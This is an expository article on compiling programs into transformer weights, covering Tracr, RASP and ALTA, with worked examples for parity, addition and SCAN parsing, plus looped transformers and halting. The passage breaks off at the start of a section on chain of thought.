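# Compiling programs into transformer weights beyond Tracr

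## What compiling a program into a transformer means

A transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models, turns each symbol of an input sequence into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. They normally come from training, in which gradient descent starts from random values and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. To make a compiled model, someone instead writes a program, and a compiler calculates weights that make the network carry it out. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) works in the reverse direction, training a transformer under constraints that allow it to be converted into a readable Python program afterwards.

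Researchers have used compiled models mainly to test tools that explain trained networks and to prove that a transformer can compute something. Such tools are hard to check on a trained network because nobody fully knows what it computes, whereas a compiled model's computation is known in advance. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built their compiler largely for these checks. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, used compiled models as proofs, showing how one fixed set of weights can add numbers of any length. Compiled models don't by themselves show how trained models work. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, warn that the way they design their networks has nothing in common with how real language models come about.

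### One layer in equations

For an input with $n$ positions, the residual stream at position $i$ is a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers. Every sub-layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

A layer has two sub-layers. Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of one or more heads, each with three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. A head computes a query $Qx_i$ and a key $Kx_i$ at every position, compares each query with all the keys, and turns the resulting scores into shares by means of the softmax function:

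$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{\lambda\,(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_m)}} \qquad\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} V \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,x_j$$

The share $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and the shares for any one $i$ add up to 1. The matrix $V$ determines which dimensions the head copies and which dimensions it writes them to. In a standard transformer the multiplier $\lambda$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query vector.

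Then comes the feed-forward sub-layer, a small network that works on each position separately:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the vectors $x_i$ are the columns of a matrix $X$, the attention step becomes $X + \sum_h V_h X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda X^\top K_h^\top Q_h X)$, where the softmax is applied to each column. Giannou and colleagues use this form. Lindner and colleagues write positions as rows and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix, $W_{QK}$, but the computation is the same.

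### Making attention select

Programs often need to copy a value from a single position, but softmax produces a blend of values from all of them. A large multiplier $\lambda$ puts nearly all the attention on the position with the best score. Suppose that position $i$ attends to three positions, and that the matching one scores 1 and the others 0. With $\lambda = 1$ the match receives about 58% of the attention and each of the others 21%, which is too even a blend for copying. With $\lambda = 10$ the match receives 99.99%, and with $\lambda = 100$ the shares of the other two fall below $10^{-43}$. The concentration depends on the product of $\lambda$ and the gap between the best score and the next, because the ratio of those two shares is $e$ raised to that product. Lindner and colleagues use 100 by default, and Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, uses 10. When several positions tie for the best score,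 they split the attention equally and the head averages their values.

The scores depend on how the vectors represent values. Compilers mostly use a one-hot encoding, which represents one of $k$ values with $k$ dimensions, setting that value's dimension to 1 and the rest to 0. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they encode the same value and 0 otherwise, so a head that extracts one variable as its query and another as its key tests whether the two are equal. For any other comparison, the compiler puts a matrix of zeros and ones between the two vectors, with a 1 for each pair of values that satisfies the comparison. Multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector on each side picks out the entry for that pair.

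If no position matched, all the scores would be 0 and the softmax would spread attention evenly over the whole sequence, even though the program selects nothing. To prevent this, Tracr requires every input to begin with a special marker token, which gets a score of ½. A match scores 1, so it gets $e^{50}$ times as much attention as the marker, and the marker gets $e^{50}$ times as much as any non-match. The head therefore attends to the marker exactly when no other position matches.

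### RASP and a three-line program

Writing such matrices by hand is slow and makes the algorithm hard to see. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Its values are sequences as long as the input. A program starts with `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations apply a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward sub-layer does. Only `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head, can move information between positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and returns a square table of true and false values with one row per query. `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and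 returns for each row the average of the values at the positions marked true.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program that computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second compares every index with every other and marks, for each position, the position itself and all the earlier ones:

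$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third line averages [1, 0, 0, 1] over the marked entries of each row and returns [1, ½, ⅓, ½].

If each row contains a single true entry, the same pair of operations moves tokens between positions. To reverse a sequence, Weiss and colleagues select at each position the key whose index equals `length - indices - 1`. For "hey", these indices are 2, 1 and 0, and aggregating the tokens gives "yeh". Reversal takes two layers because the input's length must be computed first. In the first layer, a head attends evenly to the whole sequence and averages an indicator that is 1 only at index 0. This yields $1/n$, which a feed-forward sub-layer turns into $n$ for the second layer to use in the selection.

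Weiss and colleagues compiled their programs only as far as an architecture. Their tool worked out how many layers and heads a program needs and drew its information flow, but they left the concrete weights out of scope.

### From program to weights

Tracr produces the weights in six steps. It first traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with each operation as a node in between. It then works out which values each node can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite. Including a value that never occurs in practice only wastes a dimension. The compiler uses these possible values to lay out a one-hot encoding for each variable, unless the programmer declares the variable numerical, in which case a single dimension holds its magnitude.

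In the third step, Tracr translates each node independently. An elementwise operation becomes a feed-forward block. For one-hot variables, the block is a lookup table with one hidden unit for each possible input, wired to the corresponding output. For numerical variables, the block sorts the input into buckets and assigns an output value to each. A select and its aggregate together become an attention head, in which $W_{QK}$ holds the comparison table and the matrix that serves as $V$ does the copying.

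The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers, and the fifth gives each variable its own region of the residual stream. Up to this point the model is expressed in Craft, an intermediate language with named dimensions. The last step converts Craft into the matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalisation, the rescaling of vectors that trained transformers apply between sub-layers.

The three-line program compiles into a transformer whose residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the one-hot encodings of the input's tokens and positions, including the marker, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's layers always begin with attention, but the program has to compute `is_x` before averaging it, so the first attention sub-layer does nothing. The first feed-forward sub-layer writes `is_x`, the second attention sub-layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the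 last feed-forward sub-layer also does nothing.

Counting in RASP translates less directly, because a head outputs an average, and the average doesn't show how many values went into it. Tracr uses the marker to recover the count. A head that selects the marker and $w$ other positions gives each a weight of $1/(w+1)$. If the marker has the value 1 and every other position has the value 0, the head outputs $x = 1/(w+1)$, and the next feed-forward sub-layer computes $1/x - 1 = w$. Tracr can use this count to sort a list of distinct numbers, because the number of smaller elements is the position where each element belongs.

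Logical combinations of selections are harder to compile. RASP lets a program select positions that satisfy either of two conditions. Adding the scores for the two conditions gives 2 where both hold and 1 where only one does, and the large multiplier that made selection possible then removes almost all attention from the positions that score 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of matrix avoids the problem. Tracr rejects such combinations, so the programmer must first build a combined variable with one value for each pair of original values. In practice, Lindner and colleagues could still write programs for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described.

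### Where Tracr stops

The depth of a Tracr model depends on how the program is written. Each operation must come after the operations it depends on, so the longest chain of dependencies sets the minimum number of layers. Tracr assigns layers by rules of thumb, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, notes that the models are often deeper than necessary. A better assignment would remove the extra layers, but the depth would still depend on how the program is written.

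Weiss and colleagues deliberately left loops that depend on the input out of RASP, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat an operation until some condition holds. For example, in an algorithm that moves a carry along a sum one digit per step, the programmer has to write the step out once for every digit and decide in advance how many digits the longest input will have.

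Lookup tables make the compiled transformer wider. Tracr's feed-forward blocks take at most two variables, so functions of more variables have to combine them in pairs. For a general function of three variables with ten values each, Tracr first combines two of them into one variable with 100 values, then combines that with the third in a table of $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ entries. Six such variables would need a million entries. For many functions, only a few of these combinations matter, and Shaw and colleagues designed ALTA to store conditional rules instead of the full table.

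Every variable also keeps its own dimensions through the entire network, even if only one layer uses it. Lindner and colleagues list this layout as an inefficiency of Tracr, since real models store information more compactly and probably reuse dimensions for several features. They also found that gradient descent could compress the 14-dimensional example into fewer dimensions.

Putting compiled weights into an existing language model raises a further obstacle. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), RASP and Tracr assume feed-forward sub-layers with bias terms (the $b_1$ and $b_2$ above), absolute position numbers and a residual stream that nothing rescales. Pretrained models now commonly break these assumptions by omitting the biases, encoding positions by rotating queries and keys, and normalising the stream.

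### Three places for a program

Tracr and ALTA put the program into the weights. To run another program, one compiles another model.

Giannou and colleagues put the program in the input. Their input sequence, which they compare to a punchcard, has one group of positions for instructions, one for memory and one for intermediate values. The weights contain only what is needed to carry out a single instruction. After each pass, the output becomes the next input, and the same layers execute the next instruction. None of their networks has more than thirteen layers, however long the program. The size of the input limits the program's length. Turkcan's default machine, built on the same principle, has 1,024 positions, of which 928 can hold instructions.

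A transformer can also run a program by generating tokens. A language model produces text one token at a time and reads back everything it has produced so far. If its weights contain an interpreter for some programming language, the program can come at the start of the text, whether a user supplied it or the model wrote it, and each step of execution appends a few tokens that record the result. Turkcan contrasts his own machine, where the state has a fixed size and every step takes the same amount of computation, with an interpreter of this kind by Tzamos, where the state grows for as long as the program runs. Shaw and colleagues note that generated steps are not differentiable, so gradients cannot pass through them during training, and a model typically needs examples of the steps to learn them.

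Depending on the case, a long computation therefore requires more layers in a Tracr model, more passes through a loop, or a longer text. The boundaries between these cases are not strict, however. Shaw and colleagues also wrote an ALTA program that interprets a one-instruction language, so the compiled model's weights hold the interpreter and its input holds the program to run.

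## Turning conditional rules into feed-forward weights

An ALTA programmer specifies only which variables change and under which conditions, and all other variables keep their values. Tracr instead fills the feed-forward sub-layer with complete lookup tables.

An ALTA program consists of a list of variables, a list of attention heads and one function that runs at every position. It takes a sequence of integers and returns another of the same length. Shaw and colleagues provide an interpreter, which executes the program symbolically and records each variable's value at each position, and a compiler, which turns the program into weights. For a well-formed program, the interpreter and the compiled weights produce the same results up to numerical error, so a programmer can use the interpreter to debug the program before compiling it.

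### Variables and heads

Most ALTA variables are categorical, meaning they hold one of a fixed number of integers in a one-hot encoding. A numerical variable holds a real number in a single dimension. A set variable holds several integers, with a 1 in the dimension for each member.

Each variable starts with a constant or with a value that depends on the input token or the position. The compiler writes these starting values into the embedding tables, which turn tokens and positions into the first vectors of the residual stream. It therefore needs the number of possible tokens and positions in advance. If no variable's starting value depends on the position, the program needs no position table.

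To define a head, the programmer names a query variable, a key variable and a value variable. The head selects the positions whose key equals the query and copies the value there into its own output variable. If the query is a set, the head selects every position whose key is in the set.

RASP's `select` accepts any comparison, but ALTA's heads only test for equality or membership. Membership tests can still reproduce other comparisons, because a set can list exactly the keys that a position should select. For the `<=` in the three-line program above, position 3 would start with the set {0, 1, 2, 3} as its query. The feed-forward sub-layer can also compute a suitable query before the next head runs.

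If the value is categorical, exactly one position must match. If it is numerical, the head averages all the matches, so there must be at least one. Otherwise the output is undefined, and the interpreter raises an error if a later step uses it. When a head has no matches, Tracr sends its attention to the marker token. In ALTA, the programmer must make sure no later step depends on such a head.

A head can also attend by relative position, for example always to the position immediately to the left. The compiler then adds a bias to the attention scores that depends only on the distance between two positions.

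### A program for parity

The main example in *ALTA* computes parity, that is, whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Every position has four variables of its own:

- `parity` starts as the input bit at that position and should end as the parity of all the bits up to and including it.
- `done` records whether `parity` has reached its final value. It starts at 1 at the first position and at 0 everywhere else.
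- `idx` is the position's number.
- `idx_left` is the number of the position to the left. The first position has no left neighbour and uses its own number.

Two heads use `idx_left` as their query and `idx` as their key, so every position attends to its left neighbour. One head copies the neighbour's `parity` into `parity_left`, and the other copies its `done` into `done_left`. In the first head's compiled weights, the query matrix selects the dimensions of `idx_left` and multiplies them by 100, and the key matrix selects those of `idx`. The left neighbour therefore scores 100 and every other position scores 0. Two further matrices read the two dimensions of `parity` and write the result into those of `parity_left`.

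The function that runs at each position then needs only a few lines:

```
if done == 0 and done_left == 1:
    parity = parity XOR parity_left
    done = 1
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Once a position's left neighbour is finished, the layer XORs the neighbour's parity with the position's own bit and marks the position as finished. Each pass through the layer completes one more position, so longer inputs need more passes.

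### Seven transition rules

The compiler works with transition rules, each of which changes one variable when all of its conditions hold. The parity program has seven:

| Rule | Conditions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | done = 0, done_left = 1, parity_left = 1, parity = 0 | parity becomes 1 |
| R2 | done = 0, done_left = 1, parity_left = 1, parity = 1 | parity becomes 0 |
| R3 | done = 0, done_left = 1 | done becomes 1 |
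| R4 | parity_left = 0 | parity_left becomes empty |
| R5 | parity_left = 1 | parity_left becomes empty |
| R6 | done_left = 0 | done_left becomes empty |
| R7 | done_left = 1 | done_left becomes empty |

No rule changes `parity` when `parity_left` is 0, because XOR with 0 leaves a bit as it is. R4 to R7 clear the outputs of the two heads.

A rule's conditions must include the old value of the variable it changes, so flipping `parity` takes two rules, one for each direction. No two rules for the same variable may apply at once. Both requirements follow from the way the weights carry out a change.

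The programmer can obtain the rules in two ways. The first is to write the function in Python and have ALTA run it on every possible combination of values. With 20 positions, the parity program's six variables have $2^4 \times 20^2 = 6{,}400$ combinations, which a computer can run quickly, but larger programs have far too many. The second is to specify the rules through nested loops that introduce one variable at a time. Each rule then contains only the variables introduced so far, so R3 has two conditions and R1 has four. Shaw and colleagues report that the second way almost always gives a more compact set of rules.

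### One hidden unit per rule

The compiled sub-layer computes

$$x \leftarrow x + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \sigma(u) = \max(0, \min(1, u)),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one position. The function $\sigma$ is a clipped ReLU, which also replaces numbers above 1 with 1.

Each rule gets one hidden unit, which corresponds to one row of $W_1$. The row has a 1 in the dimension of each condition and 0 elsewhere. Since $x$ consists of one-hot encodings, multiplying the row by $x$ counts how many of the conditions hold. If the rule has $N$ conditions, its bias is $1 - N$. When $c$ conditions hold, the unit therefore receives

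$$c + 1 - N.$$

The unit's value before $\sigma$ is 1 if all the conditions hold, 0 if one fails, and negative if more than one fails. After $\sigma$, it is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't.

Each column of $W_2$ makes one rule's change. It has −1 in the dimension of the variable's old value and 1 in the dimension of its new value, so adding the column to $x$ moves the 1 from the old dimension to the new one. A column that empties a variable has only the −1. Because each column subtracts a fixed old value, the rule's conditions must include that the variable has this value. If two rules for the same variable applied at once, they would subtract the same old value twice and leave −1 in its dimension.

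For the parity program, let the dimensions stand for `parity` = 0 and 1, `parity_left` = 0 and 1, `done` = 0 and 1, and `done_left` = 0 and 1, in that order. The dimensions of `idx` and `idx_left` play no part here, because no rule mentions them. The weights are then

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}
1&0&0&1&1&0&0&1\\
0&1&0&1&1&0&0&1\\
0&0&0&0&1&0&0&1\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\
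0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1
\end{pmatrix} \qquad
b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -3\\-3\\-1\\0\\0\\0\\0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}
-1&1&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&-1&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&-1&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&-1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&-1&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&-1
\end{pmatrix}$$

In a program with only categorical variables, the sum never exceeds 1, so an ordinary ReLU is enough. The upper limit matters for numerical variables. Two ordinary ReLUs can replace a clipped unit, since $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u) - \max(0, u - 1)$.

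Numerical and set variables require two additional layers at the start of the sub-layer to convert their values to one-hot form before the rules apply. The general ALTA feed-forward sub-layer therefore has four layers of weights, compared with two in a standard transformer.

Translating logical rules into network weights is older than transformers. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) cites KBANN (Towell and Shavlik, 1994), which derives a network's structure and initial weights from a set of logical statements. In a related construction, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) assembles Boolean gates in ReLU networks into simulators of Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape.

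### One step worked through

Suppose that a position has `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0 and `done_left` = 1. This happens at the second position of the input "11" on the first pass, once the heads have copied the neighbour's values. The vector is

$$x = (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1)^\top.$$

Three of R1's four conditions hold, so its unit receives $3 - 3 = 0$. All four of R2's conditions hold, which gives $4 - 3 = 1$. Both of R3's conditions hold, which gives $2 - 1 = 1$. Among the clearing rules, R5 and R7 apply. The hidden units are therefore $(0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1)$, and multiplying them by $W_2$ gives the change to each dimension:

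| | parity = 0 | parity = 1 | parity_left = 0 | parity_left = 1 | done = 0 | done = 1 | done_left = 0 | done_left = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new state has `parity` = 0 and `done` = 1, which is correct because "11" contains an even number of ones. The two variables that the heads wrote are empty, with 0 in both of their dimensions.

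The dimensions an attention head writes to have to be empty because the head adds its output to whatever is already there. This is not a problem in Tracr, since each head runs once and writes to dimensions that nothing else has used. ALTA repeats the same layer, so each head writes to the same dimensions on every pass.

The input "0011" shows what would go wrong without R4 to R7. On the first two passes, the last position copies `parity` = 1 and `done` = 0 from its left neighbour, which has not finished, so by the second pass the dimension for `parity_left` = 1 would hold 2. R2 should not apply, because `done_left` is 0, but its unit would receive 1 from `parity`, 2 from `parity_left` and 1 from `done`. That total of 4 is enough to activate the unit, and the position would flip its parity too early.

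### Rules compared with lookup tables

How much a rule set saves depends on how many of the possible combinations matter. Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of $N$ symbols belongs to a list of $V$ strings, where each symbol can take $K$ values. A lookup table needs an entry for each of the $K^N$ possible strings, but a rule set needs only one rule for each of the $V$ strings on the list. For a list of 10,000 five-letter words over a 26-letter alphabet, that means 10,000 rules instead of $26^5$, or about 11.9 million, table entries. Each rule would have six conditions, one for each letter and one for the old value of the variable that records a match, so its bias would be −5.

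The gap is much larger in their program for SCAN, a benchmark by Lake and Baroni in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command with a stack, then produces the actions from the parse. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward sub-layer because most variables are irrelevant to any one decision. Whether the parser combines symbols on the stack, for instance, depends only on the top three symbols and the next word of the command.

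Arithmetic benefits much less. ALTA can add two categorical variables only by listing the cases, and nearly every pair of numbers needs its own case. The program for decimal addition needs 884 rules, even though it handles one digit at a time. The interpreter for SUBLEQ, the one-instruction language mentioned earlier, has to subtract whole memory values. If memory can hold $N$ different values, the interpreter needs on the order of $N^3$ hidden units, compared with $\log N$ in the network that Giannou and colleagues designed by hand.

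Another drawback is that overwriting a variable can take several rules. Setting a ten-valued variable to 0 takes nine, one for each other value it might have, because each rule subtracts a specific old value. Tracr avoids this because it gives every result new dimensions.

### Limits of the language

ALTA can only test a numerical variable after rounding it to one of a list of values, called buckets, that the programmer sets in advance. A second parity program by Shaw and colleagues therefore needs a bucket for each possible count of ones. It counts them with a single head, which outputs $1/(w+1)$ for $w$ ones, as in Tracr's method for counting, and then looks up whether $w$ is even or odd. If the buckets stop at 20 ones, an input with 21 produces 1/22, which the model rounds to 1/21 and treats as 20, so it gives the wrong answer. The buckets also get closer together as the count rises, from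 0.0024 apart for 19 and 20 ones to about a millionth apart for 999 and 1,000.

The output is also restricted to the value of a categorical variable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but ALTA has no way to specify such a distribution.

Like Tracr's, ALTA's compiled models leave out layer normalisation. With it, a 1 in the residual stream would not stay a 1, and the biases, which are set according to the number of conditions in a rule, would be wrong. Because of such restrictions, Shaw and colleagues say ALTA can produce only a relatively small part of the models that a transformer's weights can express.

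### The compiler changes of 2025

Some of these limits became a problem in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025), which used ALTA in a proof about how compactly a transformer can be described. The proof compiles a Turing machine and stores the program it runs in the vectors of extra tokens before the input. Each bit of that program had to take up a single weight, and the number of weights outside those tokens could not grow with the machine's running time or memory.

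A one-hot encoding uses two dimensions for a bit, so the new version adds binary variables, which use one dimension that is either 0 or 1. A condition that such a variable equals 1 still has the weight 1. For a condition that it equals 0, the compiler uses the weight −1, so that the unit loses a point when the condition fails. The bias then only has to offset the conditions with positive weights. With binary variables, for example, R3 becomes

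$$\sigma(\text{done\_left} - \text{done}),$$

which is 1 only if `done_left` is 1 and `done` is 0.

A rule can now add a fixed amount to a numerical variable. The rule's column of $W_2$ contains the amount, and the residual connection adds it to the variable's current value. One rule that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1 therefore work for every starting value, whereas a categorical counter needs a separate rule for each value it can change from. The programmer no longer has to specify buckets for a numerical variable, but rules can use the variable as a condition only if it has them.

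The compiler also accepts several output variables, which allows probabilistic outputs. The Turing machine computes a score for each possible answer as a fraction, and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities. For example, to produce ¾, the network counts up to 3 in a numerical variable at the first position and marks four positions, including the first. An attention head then averages the variable over the marked positions, where its values are 3, 0, 0 and 0.

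Shaw and colleagues also needed a network that could start from compiled weights and continue training. They used 42 layers, and found that networks with 40 or more layers could not learn the parity task without some form of normalisation. They replaced layer normalisation with tanh, which maps each number separately to a value between −1 and 1.

Ones and zeros work poorly with tanh, which is steepest at 0 and passes small errors there almost unchanged. The adapted compiler therefore writes categorical values with −1 in place of 0 and multiplies the weights by a constant. This puts the sums far from 0, in the range where tanh is nearly flat, so that 4 and 5 both give values above 0.999. The larger weights also made the compiled model less sensitive to noise.

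## Repeating a layer until the program halts

The parity program's rules finish one position at a time, so the compiled model has to apply them repeatedly. ALTA compiles the whole program into a single layer and runs that layer in a loop, as many times as the input requires. The residual stream carries the updated variables from each pass to the next.

### A layer as a loop body

Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so adding computation means adding parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes looping a layer as a way to add computation without adding parameters. The parity layer, for example, has seven hidden units whether it runs twice or a thousand times.

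*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) proposed this design for trained models. At each step, one shared layer revises the vectors at all positions in parallel. Before each step, the model adds a code for the position and step number to every vector. ALTA adds position information only once, before the first pass, so every pass computes the same function. A program whose behavior changes between stages therefore has to record the stage in a variable.

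If the maximum number of passes is known, copying the layer that many times gives a standard transformer with the same output. A compiled model can therefore be described equally accurately as a deep transformer with repeated weights or as one program run repeatedly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested both descriptions on trained models and found support for each. A layer's effect on the final output depended on when it ran, as in an ordinary deep network. In the looped language model Ouro, each loop also left a self-contained state for the next one to continue from, but in another, Huginn, the loops were hard to separate. ALTA's loops are self-contained by design, because the variables hold everything that the next pass uses.

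### Deciding when to stop

The programmer can make the depth depend on the input by naming a variable and the value it takes when a position has finished. For parity, the variable is `done` and the value is 1. The model stops once every position has finished. Without such a condition, whoever runs the model sets the number of layers.

Universal Transformers can learn when to stop using Adaptive Computation Time (Graves, 2016). At each step, the network outputs a halting probability for every position, and a position halts when its accumulated probability is high enough. The model then copies that position's vector forward unchanged until all the others have halted or the model reaches its step limit. Dehghani and colleagues tested this on bAbI, a set of questions about short stories. The average number of steps per position rose from 2.3 for questions that depend on one fact to 3.1 for two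 facts and 3.8 for three.

According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions often omit learned halting, and the developers of one alternative called it unstable and sensitive to the setting that balances accuracy against computation. A compiled model has no such setting because its halting test only compares a variable with a fixed value.

The parity program gives the same result whether the model freezes a finished position or keeps updating it. Every rule that changes `parity` or `done` requires `done` = 0, so further passes leave both unchanged.

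### Parity on [1, 0, 1]

The table shows the four variables on the input [1, 0, 1], with the three positions listed from left to right. It omits `idx` and `idx_left` because they never change.

| Stage | parity | done | parity_left | done_left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | empty | empty |
| Pass 1, after attention | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Pass 1, after feed-forward | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | empty | empty |
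| Pass 2, after attention | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Pass 2, after feed-forward | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | empty | empty |

On the first pass, the middle position copies `parity` = 1 and `done` = 1 from its left neighbour, computes 0 XOR 1 = 1 and finishes. The last position also copies its neighbour's values, but nothing changes there because that neighbour had not finished when the pass began. On the second pass, the last position copies the middle position's new parity, computes 1 XOR 1 = 0 and finishes. All three positions now have `done` = 1, so the model stops and outputs [1, 1, 0]. The last number is the parity of the whole input, which contains two ones.

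An input of length $N$ takes $N-1$ passes because a result can move only one position per pass. The first position is finished from the start, and each pass finishes the next one. Stopping early leaves the remaining positions with their original input bits. After two passes on a five-bit input, for example, only the first three positions hold correct parities.

### Why position numbers limit the length

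This program finds the left neighbour by its position number, so the compiler needs a one-hot encoding for every possible position. For inputs of up to 20 bits, `idx` and `idx_left` take up 40 of the 48 dimensions that the program's variables need. The table of starting vectors has 20 rows, so a 21st position would have no starting values for either variable. Longer inputs require recompiling with a larger table.

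Shaw and colleagues also wrote a version that uses relative positions. In its two heads, the query and the key are the same constant everywhere, so all positions would match equally without a bias. A bias that depends only on distance restricts each head to the position one step to the left, so the program needs no position numbers. The four remaining variables are binary and take up eight dimensions, and the feed-forward sub-layer still has seven hidden units.

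Without position numbers, the program can't identify the first position by its index, so the input begins with a START token whose `parity` is 0 and whose `done` is 1. START has no left neighbour to copy from, but its parity is unaffected because it is already finished. It counts towards the length, so the bits 1, 0, 1 now occupy four positions and take three passes.

So the same weights compute parity for inputs of any length, as long as the model can run enough passes. A version with a fixed 40 layers would handle at most 40 bits.

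### Adding two numbers

The addition program also avoids position numbers. For 34 + 56, its input is START, 3, 4, +, 5, 6, END, and it writes the answer at the positions of the second number.

Three variables serve as pointers, each 1 at a single position and 0 everywhere else. `ptr_a` marks the current digit of the first number, `ptr_b` marks the current digit of the second, and `ptr_out` marks where the next digit of the answer goes. To read a digit, a head uses a constant 1 as its query and `ptr_a` or `ptr_b` as its key. It selects the marked position and copies the digit there to every position in the sequence. Every position can then compute the same sum and carry, but only the one that `ptr_out` marks stores the resulting digit.

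To move the pointers, each position copies the pointer values of its right neighbour, which shifts every mark one place to the left. A variable called `step` records whether the program is setting up, adding, writing the final carry or finished. For 34 + 56, the passes are:

| Pass | Digits read | Carry before | Digit written | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: place the pointers | – | 0 | – | 0 |
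| 2: add | 4 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: add | 3 and 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4: detect START | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 5: write the carry | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final carry goes to the position of the plus sign. In this example, the carry is a leading zero, but for 99 + 99 it would be the 1 in 198.

Shaw and colleagues give the required depth as $N+2$ layers, where $N$ is the number of digits in the larger number. Tracing their printed listing by hand gives $N+3$, as in the table, because the program uses a separate pass to detect that `ptr_a` has reached START. The listing works only if both numbers have the same number of digits, because it stops adding when the first number runs out of digits. Adding 5 and 123 therefore requires writing 005 + 123.

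They tested the compiled model on sampled pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and it got every sum right.

### Storing a stack and a tree

The program for SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", needs data structures that grow and shrink. It uses a shift-reduce parser, which reads a command from left to right and keeps unfinished phrases on a stack. A shift places the next word on the stack. When the top symbols match the right-hand side of a grammar rule, a reduce replaces them with a single symbol.

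Shaw and colleagues store the stack and the parse tree in extra "memory" tokens added to the input. Some of these tokens' positions serve as stack cells and others as tree entries. Each position has one variable for a stack symbol and another for a grammar rule. Every position also stores the same pointers to the next free stack cell, the top three stack cells, the next free tree entry and the next input word.

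At the start of each pass, four heads use the pointers to copy the top three stack symbols and the next word to every position. All positions then make the same choice between shifting and reducing. A position writes a new symbol or rule only if its number matches the place where that symbol or rule belongs.

"Jump twice" takes four parsing steps. NT stands for a phrase that the parser has already recognised:

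| Pass | Action | Stack afterwards | Added to the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | jump | – |
| 2 | Reduce | NT | NT → jump |
| 3 | Shift | NT, twice | – |
| 4 | Reduce | NT | NT → NT twice |

On the fourth pass, the rule covers two symbols, so the program writes NT into the lower of the two cells and moves the stack pointer back by one. The upper cell still contains "twice", but the pointer now marks that cell as free, and the next shift will overwrite it.

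Once the parse is complete, the program traverses the tree to produce the actions, here JUMP JUMP. The output can be longer than the command, so the memory tokens must also leave room for it.

The compiled model has 13 attention heads and solves every example in the SCAN dataset. The longest examples need up to 512 layers because each pass performs only one small step of parsing or traversal. Shaw and colleagues think a program with fewer layers probably exists.

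Unlike the addition program, this one depends on position numbers, because its pointers store them. Compiling the model therefore fixes the number of positions. More positions also require more rules, because ALTA can only test whether a position's number equals a pointer by listing each possible value.

### Looping over depth or over tokens

Generating intermediate steps as tokens, known as chain of thought, is also a loop, but it runs over the length of the text.

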